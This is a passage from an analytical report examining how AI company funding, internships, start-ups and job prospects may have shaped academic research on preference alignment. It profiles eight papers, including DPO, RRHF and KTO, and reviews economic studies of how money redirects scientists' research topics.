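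Arena depended on AI companies before it incorporated. As a university project that needed the latest models, it had to stay on good terms with the companies that supplied them, and its organizers may have made concessions one at a time. Selling evaluations to the same companies gave the organizers a financial reason to keep making concessions.

The University of California also has a financial interest. Its investment office co-led Arena's seed round, according to LMArena, and the company's $150 million round in January 2026. Stoica, a Berkeley professor, became the company's chairman. If a dispute arose over his two roles, the university would have to judge it while owning part of the company.

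Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded Gray Swan, and chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, according to his website. OpenAI uses Gray Swan's platform. In *Short Bio*, Robey describes working as a postdoctoral researcher under Kolter while affiliated with Gray Swan. These ties are public and don't prove that anyone acted improperly. But a junior researcher in that position might hesitate to publish a result that hurt the company, and outsiders would not know.

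Universities have rules for professors who also run companies. The University of California generally limits professors on nine-month appointments to 39 days of outside professional work per academic year and requires approval before they take an executive position in a company. Running a start-up takes much more time, so a professor who does it will usually need leave or a reduced appointment. The National Science Foundation requires universities to have researchers disclose significant financial interests and to manage any conflicts. These rules cover time, money and disclosure, so a professor could follow all of them and still suggest that every new student work on a topic that suits the company.

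### How many researchers the start-ups could have moved

The companies involved few academics. The Chatbot Arena paper had eleven authors and the KTO paper had five. Zhang's profile lists 28 employees at Arena, while the job site Built In Dublin's *Arena (arena.ai)* lists 58. People who work there full time no longer write university papers. Angelopoulos says that without the company he would now be a professor.

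Five of the companies, not counting Gray Swan, had ties to preference research. If each was connected with a group that wrote six preference papers a year, which is a generous estimate, those groups would have written 30 a year. Xue and colleagues counted more than 200 a year by 2025, so the groups would account for at most 15%. The companies would have caused an even smaller share, because most of the groups already worked on preferences. Movva and colleagues' figures imply roughly 175 preprints on human feedback in the first eight months of 2023, before Nexusflow had raised its seed round and long before Arena was a business.

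The founders' example could have reached many more people. Suppose a student thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of owning 5% of a company worth $3.1 billion. On average, that chance is worth

$$0.001 \times 0.05 \times \$3.1 \text{ billion} = \$155{,}000$$

That is less than a year's pay in the post-training jobs described earlier, so a student who did this calculation would care more about getting hired. But students may not do it, and Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

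Timing limits how much this could explain. Arena announced its $100 million in May 2025, after much of the field had turned to reasoning. Nexusflow's funding in September 2023 came early enough to have inspired some of the DPO variants of 2024, but $10.6 million for a cybersecurity assistant gave researchers little reason to take up preference research. Academics could also profit from start-ups in other subjects. Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist, co-founded Kumo in 2022 to make predictions such as which customers will leave, and Nvidia bought it in 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Berkeley students who wanted to become founders could already imitate Stoica's earlier companies, which sold data and computing systems.

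The influence of Arena's example might show up in later research on evaluation. Other groups have already copied its method. *DSArena* (2026) has people compare AI-written data analyses, and mentions a similar site for scientific questions. These groups may have just thought it was a good method. A fairer test would compare the number of papers on voting sites with the number that extend an equally well-known benchmark that never became a company. If both numbers grew at similar rates until May 2025 and the number on voting sites then grew faster, especially among students who later sought investment, the founders' success would be a likely reason.

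## Who funded and wrote the best-known academic papers

Individual papers sometimes show how a piece of research began, which figures for whole fields rarely do. Authors name their employers and funders, and a few explain who had the idea. Eight well-known papers from April 2023 to March 2024 make a useful small sample. Each has a university author, introduces a method, tool or dataset for preference training, and is cited by at least one of the other seven. Other papers would also meet these criteria, so the choice is partly a matter of judgment. Ranking papers by citations would be stricter.

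*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) came out in April 2023. *RRHF* trained a chatbot to rank several answers in the same order as a reward model. *RAFT* had a model write many answers to each prompt and then trained it on the best ones. DPO followed in May, as did *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a simulator in which commercial language models act as annotators. In October, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) released a large dataset of answers with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.

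The other three date from early 2024. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human answers to its own. KTO trains a model on single answers labeled good or bad. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines preference training with the supervised stage.

| Paper | Universities | Companies on the first page | Funding and computing the authors name | Lead authors' known company jobs |
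|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, Yuan and colleagues | Tsinghua | Alibaba | Alibaba's research intern program | Both at Alibaba at the time |
| RAFT, Dong and colleagues | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Illinois | None | None | Not established |
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | Stanford | None | Office of Naval Research, Stanford grants, fellowships; Stanford computing | Before: Google, Samsung. After: Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
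| AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues | Stanford, Toronto | None | Chen Institute, Open Philanthropy, fellowships; computing from Stanford and Stability AI | After: OpenAI |
| UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues | Tsinghua, Illinois, Renmin | ModelBest, Ping An Technology, Tencent | Chinese government programs | Not established |
| SPIN, Chen and colleagues | UCLA | None | National Science Foundation, Sloan fellowship | Not established |
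| KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues | Stanford | Contextual AI | None | Intern at Contextual AI at the time |
| ORPO, Hong and colleagues | KAIST (South Korea) | None | Not established | Not established |

If a paper has joint first authors, the last column covers any of them. The first four papers came out before August 2023, when Lambert noticed the rise in RLHF preprints. Of these four, only RRHF had a company author.

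### How DPO began at Stanford

DPO has six authors, and Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell share first authorship. At the end, the paper explains in some detail who did what.

DPO seems to have come from two conversations. Rafailov and Mitchell discussed whether a reward model could score an answer one token at a time, the way a language model writes it. Sharma started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression, in which a model imitates past actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well. Rafailov then derived the DPO formula. Mitchell wrote the first working version, ran the first experiments, and later recruited people to check the results. In that study, people preferred DPO's summaries to a PPO-trained model's 58% of the time.

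DPO starts from an expression for the best possible model, which the paper credits to four earlier papers. The oldest is a 2007 paper on using weighted regression to control robots, and another came out of Tomasz Korbak's company internship. The internship was therefore one source of a method with no company author, but it was hardly essential, since the robotics paper was published fifteen years before Korbak's.

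This account begins when the three students were already talking about reward models, so it doesn't explain what drew them to the subject.

None of the funding came directly from an AI company. Mitchell had a Stanford fellowship. The group also had a grant from the US Navy's research office and a seed grant from a Stanford program on generative AI in education, and a Stanford research center provided part of the computing. One of the supervisors, Stefano Ermon, was also affiliated with CZ Biohub, a nonprofit research institute that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Priscilla Chan fund. Technology money was therefore indirectly involved, but nothing suggests that it was tied to a particular research topic.

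### How RRHF began at Alibaba

RRHF appeared a little over four months after ChatGPT. Five of its six authors worked only for Alibaba's research arm. The sixth, Hongyi Yuan, gave both Alibaba and Tsinghua University as affiliations and was joint first author with Zheng Yuan of Alibaba. The acknowledgments credit Alibaba's program for research interns, so Hongyi Yuan was probably an intern there.

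Yuan and colleagues complained that PPO was "complex in coding and hyperparameter tuning", meaning they had to adjust many settings by hand before it worked. PPO also normally keeps four models in memory: the chatbot, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a model that estimates how much reward to expect.

RRHF needs only one or two models during training. Before training starts, several sources write answers to each prompt. They can include the chatbot itself, ChatGPT or a person. A reward model or a human gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$. The chatbot gives the same answer an average log-probability per token, $p_i$. Training tries to make this sum small:

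$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

The sum covers every pair in which answer $i$ scored lower than answer $j$. If the worse answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 and the better one −1.2, the pair adds 0.2. Once the better answer is more probable, the pair adds nothing. A second term trains the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring answer.

RRHF reports that human judges preferred its method to PPO in 27% of comparisons, preferred PPO in 25%, and called the rest ties. Writing the answers took four to six hours on eight processors, and training took about as long again. At the $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier, a run would cost between $256 and $384, so a university group could have afforded the experiment. RRHF also drew on university work. It reports that the method adds only 30 lines to ordinary supervised training code, and its example of such code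 is the script for Stanford's Alpaca chatbot.

RAFT is a useful comparison for judging whether the idea behind RRHF needed Alibaba. RAFT's ten authors were all at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, one of them jointly with the University of Illinois. Dong and colleagues also objected to keeping four models in memory, and they found a similar solution. The chatbot generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the chatbot trains on those, then repeats the process. Each group describes the other's paper as contemporary with its own, and Dong and colleagues call RRHF independent work.

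Academics would almost certainly have had a simple alternative to PPO that spring even if Alibaba had never taken on an intern. But the internship may have made a large difference to Hongyi Yuan, who might otherwise have spent those months on something else. Alibaba's authors wanted to imitate "the real scenario of training a ChatGPT-like model", and they used RRHF to build one called Wombat. An intern who joined them would have found it hard to work on an unrelated subject. The paper doesn't identify who proposed the project, so Alibaba may have steered Yuan towards RLHF, or it may have picked a student who already wanted to study it.

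### Joint papers with start-ups

The commercial motive for KTO is clearer. Its first author, Kawin Ethayarajh, was a Stanford researcher interning at Contextual AI. Of the other four authors, two worked for the company, one was at Stanford, and one was affiliated with both. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that good-or-bad labels are "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preference pairs, and that this makes it easier to train models in production.

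One KTO experiment imitated the lopsided data a business might have. The researchers discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. They had expected the weaker labels to help only when there were many more of them, but KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data.

Ethayarajh had probably worked on preferences before the internship. KTO cites a 2022 paper by Ethayarajh and two others as the source of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses votes in online communities as a sign of which answers people like. Contextual AI therefore seems to have selected someone with relevant experience. It may then have steered the preference research from pairs of answers towards labels on single answers.

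UltraFeedback had twelve authors. Three worked at Ping An Technology, part of a Chinese insurance group, and one at Tencent. Guanming Yao was at both Tsinghua and ModelBest. Cui and colleagues thank only Chinese government programs. They write that leading companies had widely adopted learning from human feedback, but that it was rarely used for open models, mainly for lack of data. They collected about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 rate each answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Either a company or a university could have wanted this dataset, so it is hard to attribute the choice of topic to one or the other.

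Liu Zhiyuan, now ModelBest's chief scientist, listed only a Tsinghua affiliation, though Liu may have taken the company title after the paper came out. Yao's ModelBest affiliation, on the first page, was the only sign that the company was connected with the work.

### Papers from universities alone

Chen and colleagues at UCLA trace SPIN to theorists' work around 1990 on whether a weak learning method can become a strong one without extra data. They also cite programs that learned backgammon and Go by playing against themselves. In SPIN, a chatbot answers prompts for which human answers already exist. Training then treats the human answer as better than the chatbot's, using a formula much like DPO's, and the process repeats with the improved chatbot. This raised one model's average score on six standard tests from 58.1 to 63.2 with no new human data.

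ORPO's three authors, all at the South Korean university KAIST, give a more specific reason. Hong and colleagues trained a small model on the winning answers alone and found that it became more likely to write the losing ones too. Supervised training had taught it the right kind of conversation, but nothing had discouraged the bad answers. They added a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

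$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in an answer. If it is 0.5 for the winner and 0.2 for the loser, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the penalty is about 0.22. If the two answers are equally probable, the penalty is 0.69. ORPO adds a small multiple of this penalty to the ordinary supervised loss, so it needs no frozen copy and no separate preference stage. Two months later, *SimPO* (2024) also removed the frozen copy. It scores an answer by the model's own probability and trains the model to score the winner above the loser by a set margin.

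SPIN began with a theoretical question and ORPO with an experiment on a small model. Neither required contact with a company, though the researchers could still have had the job market in mind.

The grants better show what academics were free to do. Public grant numbers usually contain a year, which suggests that the naval grant behind DPO dates from 2020 and the three National Science Foundation awards behind SPIN from 2019, 2020 and 2022. One of SPIN's awards has the prefix of the foundation's chemistry division. UltraFeedback's main grant comes from a 2022 round of a Chinese national research program. The funders had therefore made these awards before the surge, and mostly before ChatGPT existed. Professors with flexible public money could move students to preference training without winning a new grant or asking a company for help.

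AlpacaFarm had more varied supporters. Its acknowledgements list the Chen Institute, a philanthropic body, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on the risks of AI, for help with data collection, and Stability AI, a start-up best known for image generators, for computing. AlpacaFarm is the only one of the eight papers known to name a company as a source of computing. Open Philanthropy's support shows that concern about AI safety could also bring money to this subject, even when no company needed staff.

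### What the authors took from companies without a formal tie

All eight papers relied on models or data that companies had released or sold. Each used at least one company's model weights in its experiments, most often Meta's or Mistral's. Seven also took training data, test data or evaluation prompts from a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic published in 2022. The eighth, SPIN, used conversations generated with OpenAI's models.

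Anthropic's dataset may have influenced what academics studied more than the free model weights did. A student can use the weights for almost any research on language, but a collection of preferred and rejected answers is useful for little besides preference training. Anthropic had also released the dataset before ChatGPT came out, so it was already available when interest rose.

At least five of the groups used GPT-4 to judge answers instead of paying people. Dubois and colleagues put the price of simulated judgments at $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. At those prices, the around 100,000 comparisons used for InstructGPT's reward model would cost $600 if simulated and about $30,000 if made by people. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time. Dubois's group also ranked a set of training methods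 using each kind of feedback, and the two rankings were almost the same.

AlpacaFarm was also a reaction to company secrecy. It complains that outsiders understood these methods poorly because developers published so little about them. People had only recently learned that just one model in OpenAI's InstructGPT series used PPO, which led some to ask whether reinforcement learning mattered much. A company can create a research topic by withholding an answer, even if it doesn't want academics to find it.

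OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made experiments cheaper for anyone who wanted to run them, but didn't choose the researchers or hire them for the project. Several of the papers would have been much harder to write without this help, yet it doesn't fit any of the four channels and wouldn't show up in a count of affiliations and grants.

### Company ties before publication and jobs afterwards

Four of the eight papers had a visible company tie when they came out:

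- **Internships and joint papers:** three papers (RRHF, UltraFeedback and KTO), two of them involving interns.
- **Start-ups:** two of the same papers, UltraFeedback with ModelBest and KTO with Contextual AI.
- **Compute:** AlpacaFarm. RRHF and KTO probably used company machines too, since their student authors were working at companies, but neither paper credits a company for computing.

Two of DPO's lead authors had also held company positions, but apparently on other subjects.

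Three joint papers out of eight is not unusual. Roughly 30% of all AI papers are joint, and if the same were true of preference papers, a random sample of eight would contain three or more joint papers about 45% of the time. The sample is therefore too small to show whether companies were more involved in this subject than in others.

The only known company ties that came after the papers were jobs. Sharma, Mitchell and AlpacaFarm's lead author, Yann Dubois, all took company jobs afterwards. Of the three, only Dubois had no known earlier company position.

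A job that starts in 2024 can be connected to a paper from 2023, even though it can't have caused it. The company may have hired people because of the papers they wrote, which is selection, or students may have chosen a topic because they expected it to lead to a job.

The number of students companies hire does not show how many chose their topic because they hoped for a job. Suppose ten students write preference papers in 2023, and companies later hire six of them. All ten may simply have been curious, or five may have been students who would have studied robots if there had been no jobs to hope for. An observer would see the same six hires in either case, although the prospect of jobs would account for half the papers in the second case and none in the first. Even if companies hired all ten, an observer could not tell from the hires how many had changed topic.

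Only evidence from before the papers could separate the two, such as a thesis proposal or messages in which a student compares topics. DPO's list of contributions is the closest thing in these eight papers, but it covers ideas and doesn't mention careers. Later jobs are also easier to trace for some people than for others. A move to OpenAI appears on profile pages and in company documents, while a graduate who takes a low-profile teaching post may leave very few records.

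### How many ties the papers leave out

Authors decide what to put in their acknowledgments, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, a 2026 study by Joseph Bak-Coleman and three colleagues, shows how much they can leave out. The team took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each of the 1,210 authors, they searched public records for any year in which the person had worked for, been funded by or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted ties that fell within the three to five years that the journal's own rules cover.

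| Articles on social media | Share |
|---|---|
| Company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| Tie visible anywhere in the article | 20% |
| Tie found in public records | 49% |

More than half of the ties were therefore invisible to readers of the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie covered by the journal's rules. The figure of 49% is probably too low. The team could also check the CVs of academics who edited some of these articles, and found that published acknowledgments and lists of awards had revealed only 14% of the years in which those editors received company funding.

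If preference papers followed the same pattern, about 36% of those with no visible tie would have a hidden one. RAFT, DPO, SPIN and ORPO show no tie, so one or two of them would probably have a hidden one, which would raise the total from four of the eight papers to five or six. DPO may be one of them, because the paper doesn't mention Sharma's time at Google Brain or Mitchell's internship at Google.

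That estimate is rough, and it may be too low for machine learning, where company internships are so common. Among students at ACL 2022, 74% had held a company internship or scholarship. If each student author independently had the same chance, a paper by three students would have a 98% chance of including at least one who had. If internships and scholarships count as company ties, nearly every paper in the field has one, so the count is no longer useful.

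Counting papers also makes ties look more common than counting people does. In the social media research, 49% of articles had a tie but only 21% of authors did, because an article counts as tied if even one of its authors is. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie, so looking only at prominent researchers would overstate how common ties are.

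Choosing famous papers creates a similar problem. Articles with company ties received about twice as much attention as the others, and Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded AI papers are cited more. Suppose 30 of 100 preference papers have a company tie, and that 10% of papers with ties become famous, compared with 5% of the rest. On average, 3 papers with ties and 3.5 without become famous, so papers with ties make up 46% of the famous papers but only 30% of the field. Four of the eight papers examined here have ties, which could easily happen in a field where most papers had no visible company tie.

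A paper's fame can also depend on what companies do after it comes out. DPO became better known when Mistral and Meta used it. An equally good method that no company needed might have attracted fewer citations and so been left off any list of landmark papers. The eight papers therefore probably overstate how often academics worked on things that companies wanted. More of the authors also had company ties than the acknowledgments show.

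## What is known about how money and careers change research topics

Around the time ChatGPT came out, three research teams asked academics more or less directly why they had taken up their topics, but none asked about preference alignment. Economists prefer to study what scientists do when money or job prospects change. Most of their evidence comes from biology and medicine, so it applies only partly to AI students.

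### What researchers say about influence

*A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) is based on interviews conducted from May 2022 to March 2023 with 90 academics in the United States, Britain and Australia. All of them belonged to university research networks that use the AI label. Some said they had adjusted their research to fit companies' interests. One scholar in the humanities or social sciences described "a pragmatic choice" to build an agenda that could win funding, and thought they would have done more traditional work if they had been free to choose.

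As the scholar remembers it, this was steering, but the pressure seems to have come more from the university and its funders than from a company. Berman and colleagues assign much of the responsibility to governments and universities, because these institutions reward academics for finding company partners. Other interviewees described their work differently to make it look closer to what companies wanted. One computer scientist said funders risk everybody deciding that their last ten years of work "is AI after all". A count of topics based on titles and abstracts could record such relabeling as a change of subject.

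Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language-technology researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Many of the career pressures interviewees described came from inside the field. After an important new method appears, many papers apply it to one task after another, which interviewees called "following the bandwagon" and "land grab stuff". Such papers are quick to produce, likely to work and often well cited, and some interviewees had written them early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. The DPO variants of 2024 fit this pattern well. A student can have a strong career motive for writing such a paper even if no company is hiring, because universities also value publications and citations.

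Interviewees also saw shared software as a kind of hidden funding, because it makes some projects easier and the rest harder by comparison. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one said. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main language-technology archive cited a single model, Google's BERT.

One older interviewee remembered DARPA, the American military's research agency, deliberately changing the field. The agency had once paid for speculative work with few conditions. Under a director who took over in 2001, it wanted measurable progress every year, and the field began to organize itself around benchmark scores.

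*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 poll of 327 language-technology researchers who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Of those who took a side, 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction. The figure was 82% among academics and 58% among company researchers. The sample was about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. Even so, the poll shows that many academics were already worried about companies' influence six months before ChatGPT was released.

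### How far people can report their own motives

The poll asked respondents about the field, not about their own choices. A person can easily believe that companies have too much influence over other people's topics while feeling sure they chose their own freely.

Interviews are more helpful for telling steering from selection, but this requires knowing what a person would have done without the incentive, and even a candid person can report only what they thought and hoped at the time. Suppose Ana took up RLHF in 2023 partly because ChatGPT fascinated her and partly because she wanted a job. If either reason alone would have been enough, the prospect of a job mattered to her but didn't change her topic. She could describe both motives honestly without knowing whether either would have been enough.

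Researchers may also be reluctant to admit that they chose a topic because it was popular, since Gururaja's interviewees mostly looked down on bandwagon papers. The interviews largely missed the people most exposed to the job market. Interviewees needed at least three publications, and Gururaja and colleagues acknowledge hearing little from junior graduate students.

Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. In the 2022 poll, respondents guessed on average that 47% of the field thought bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues note that a young researcher may avoid an important topic because they wrongly believe the community doesn't value it. The same mistake could draw students into a topic that few of their colleagues value.

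A survey can avoid some of these problems by assigning hypothetical grants at random. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked academics how they would change their research if they received grants of various sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on academics without tenure. Longer and larger grants both reduced the emphasis on speed. Because the grants were randomly assigned, they must explain the differences in the answers, but the answers only show how academics predicted they would respond.

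### What it costs to redirect a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers, is the best-known study of how real money affects scientists' choice of topic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, sometimes holds grant competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as brain tumors in children. Myers used data on how much each competition offered, how close each scientist's earlier papers were to its topic, and who applied. If scientists skip a competition with more money slightly outside their field and enter one with less money inside it, Myers can estimate from those choices how much money it would take to get them to change topics.

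Getting a scientist to change topics would take a lot of money. According to the abstract of a study's early draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. The study's online appendix gives the example of a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that team, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The difference between those two projects is one standard deviation.

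*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a larger change of 30% in research topic would cost roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant. Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

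Myers also tested whether winning changed scientists' work. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. The winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the competition's topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found a similar shift in clean energy. After scientists won grants, their papers moved further toward the grant's topic than those of similar scientists in a comparison group. The shift was largest in a program designed to attract newcomers to the field, and smaller under general calls from the National Science Foundation (NSF). If AI research followed the same pattern, Microsoft's broad themes would have moved academics less than Anthropic's fellowships,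 which assign people to projects.

Scientists have good reason to stay close to the topics they already work on. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work fell steeply as researchers moved further from their earlier work. They call this the "pivot penalty".

### Changing topic before any money arrives

Grant studies cover people who apply for money, but students who follow the job market respond to jobs they may never get. Recent evidence from economics shows that academics respond to prospects alone. In February 2025, American federal agencies began flagging research that used any of a long list of words, including "diversity" and "climate change". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses 14,412 economics working papers from 2020 to 2025 to compare authors at American universities that relied heavily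 on the NSF with authors at those that relied on it less.

After the list came out, papers from the more dependent universities became 7.5 percentage points less likely, relative to papers from the others, to use a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. The drop did not depend on papers that acknowledged NSF money. Rohner and colleagues conclude that researchers were thinking about future grants and careers. They also found the decline in the full texts, so researchers had changed more than their abstracts.

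This makes it more plausible that job prospects could change what researchers study within a year. But the economists faced a threat while the government was canceling existing grants, and people may respond more strongly to a threat than to an opportunity. Dropping a subject is also easier than learning to train a language model.

### How much pay scientists give up for freedom

If researchers value their independence, companies should have to pay them more to give it up. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested this with biologists who were looking for jobs in 1998 and 1999. The main sample was 66 people with 166 job offers between them. Stern compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two in comparisons across people.

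Employers that let scientists publish offered about 25% less, or around $15,000 a year given average offers of a little over $60,000. Offers were also lower where scientists could continue their earlier research. The estimate for publishing is fragile, however, because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the result must depend on the few that didn't, probably a dozen or so.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need to accept jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, while others cared little and a few seemed to see it as a burden. Those with greater scientific ability tended to care more about publishing. If AI students' preferences for their research topics vary as much, a modest reward could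 lead those with weak preferences to switch topics without changing what the rest work on.

### What studies of AI researchers add

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) comes closest to measuring steering in AI itself. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and compared the papers each person wrote with their university team to those they wrote with their company team. At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, compared with 38 for other papers. Yue attributes most of this gap to companies recruiting researchers whose work is highly cited anyway. After adjusting for field, company involvement raised citations for the same person's papers by 12% to 44%.

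The same researcher was also more likely to work on language technology or engineering when on a company team, and less likely to work on problems from medicine, biochemistry or physics. Yue reads this as a sign that companies constrain what people study.

The difference Yue found could also arise without the company changing what a professor studies. A professor might have planned projects on both reward models and proteins anyway, then done the first with the company team and the second with the university team. Ruling this out would require comparing everything the professor wrote before and after joining the company.

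In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) studied 711 projects on publicly funded American supercomputers. A committee judged how much computing each project needed, and administrators then cut the awards by a formula because there wasn't enough for everyone. The size of the cut therefore had little to do with the project's quality. A 10% larger award led to 15% more papers, a surprisingly large effect. Researchers with more computing also moved towards newer and less popular topics, and their papers were cited less.

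If company compute credits worked the same way, they would have drawn academics away from the most popular topic, which by 2024 was direct preference optimization (DPO). But credits tied to a theme may work differently, and most of these projects were probably not about AI.

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. The researchers were more concerned about finding skilled people and data than about computing. According to CSET's summary, a shortage of talent also limited their choice of projects more than a shortage of computing did. This is consistent with academics choosing cheap experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO) partly for reasons other than cost.

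Recent studies of company funding describe patterns but don't identify their causes. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* reports that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, and that company-funded papers increasingly cited one another. Companies may have funded subjects that were already popular, or their money may have helped make the subjects popular.

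*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists. Papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology company better than they predicted a university job. To test whether the paper itself mattered, Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers whose work a leading conference had accepted with similar researchers whose work it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by two to six percentage points. Students therefore had an incentive to publish. The study doesn't test whether this incentive affected their choice of topics, and its data on moves cover 2005 to 2020. Researchers who do move write fewer papers, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, which followed 42,000 AI researchers.

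### What carries over to AI students

Familiarity probably matters in alignment research too. Researchers who already knew reinforcement learning or the theory of choice had little more to learn before they could work on RLHF, and several of the people behind the best-known papers came from those fields. Myers's work suggests that such researchers would be the first to switch, whether out of curiosity or for money.

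The prices almost certainly don't carry over to AI research. A biologist who changes direction may need new equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000, whereas an AI student can download a model and a dataset in an afternoon. Students also have less earlier work to abandon than the established scientists who compete for NIH grants. A grant pays for research, while a company salary goes to the researcher, so $1 million of one isn't equivalent to $1 million of the other.

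The comparison is a little better for professors. Microsoft's $20,000 in credits was 0.5% of what Myers thought it would cost to get a biologist to change research direction by 30%. Even if the cost for an AI professor were twenty times lower, the credits would have covered only a tenth of it.

The effect faded, but that matters less here than it did for the NIH, which wanted lasting change. Preference alignment grew fastest over about two years, so a temporary shift would have been enough.

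### A formula for the companies' share

None of these studies gives the share of preference papers that would not exist without company demand. Epidemiologists have a formula for that kind of question, which they use to estimate, for example, how many cases of a disease are due to smoking. They call the answer the attributable fraction:

$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{p\,(R-1)}{1+p\,(R-1)}$$

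Here $p$ is the share of researchers a channel reached. $R$ is how many times as likely a researcher is to write a preference paper with that contact as the same researcher would be without it. If contact makes no difference, $R$ is 1 and the fraction is zero.

Imagine 1,000 researchers, each with a 10% chance of writing a preference paper if no company is involved. On average they write 100 papers. Now suppose a channel reaches 21% of them, which is close to the joint share of papers in language technology and machine learning, and doubles their chance. Those 210 people write 42 papers instead of 21. The total rises to 121, of which 21 are due to the channel:

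$$\frac{0.21 \times (2-1)}{1 + 0.21 \times (2-1)} = \frac{0.21}{1.21} \approx 17\%$$

The assumed 10% cancels out, so any other starting chance would give the same answer.

Or suppose the channel reaches 74% of researchers, the share of student authors at ACL 2022 with a company internship or scholarship, but raises their chance by only half:

$$\frac{0.74 \times (1.5-1)}{1 + 0.74 \times (1.5-1)} = \frac{0.37}{1.37} \approx 27\%$$

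A weak influence on many people can therefore matter more than a strong influence on a few. But both values of $R$ are assumptions. Nobody has measured $R$ for internships, joint papers or any other channel, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed $R$ | If the channel reaches 21% | If it reaches 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% |
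| 5 | 46% | 75% |

To account for half of the papers, a channel that reached 21% of researchers would have to make them almost six times as likely to write one. A channel that reached 74% would have to make them about 2.4 times as likely.

Selection can badly distort estimates of $R$ that compare researchers who have company ties with those who don't. Suppose 10 of 100 students already study reward models. A company takes 20 interns, including 8 of those 10, and nobody changes topic. Then 40% of the interns study reward models, compared with 2.5% of the other 80 students. The apparent $R$ is 16, so by the formula the company caused 75% of the reward-model work, when the true figure is zero.

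The value of $p$ must also be chosen carefully, because it describes everyone who might have written a preference paper, not only those who did. The joint share of papers only roughly approximates the share of people, and authors at ACL 2022 were a selected group, since they had all published at a leading conference. The 17% and the 27% cannot be added together, because many researchers with joint papers had also been interns. The formula counts enabling as well as steering, because it depends only on whether the paper would have existed.

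### Why the formula fails for jobs

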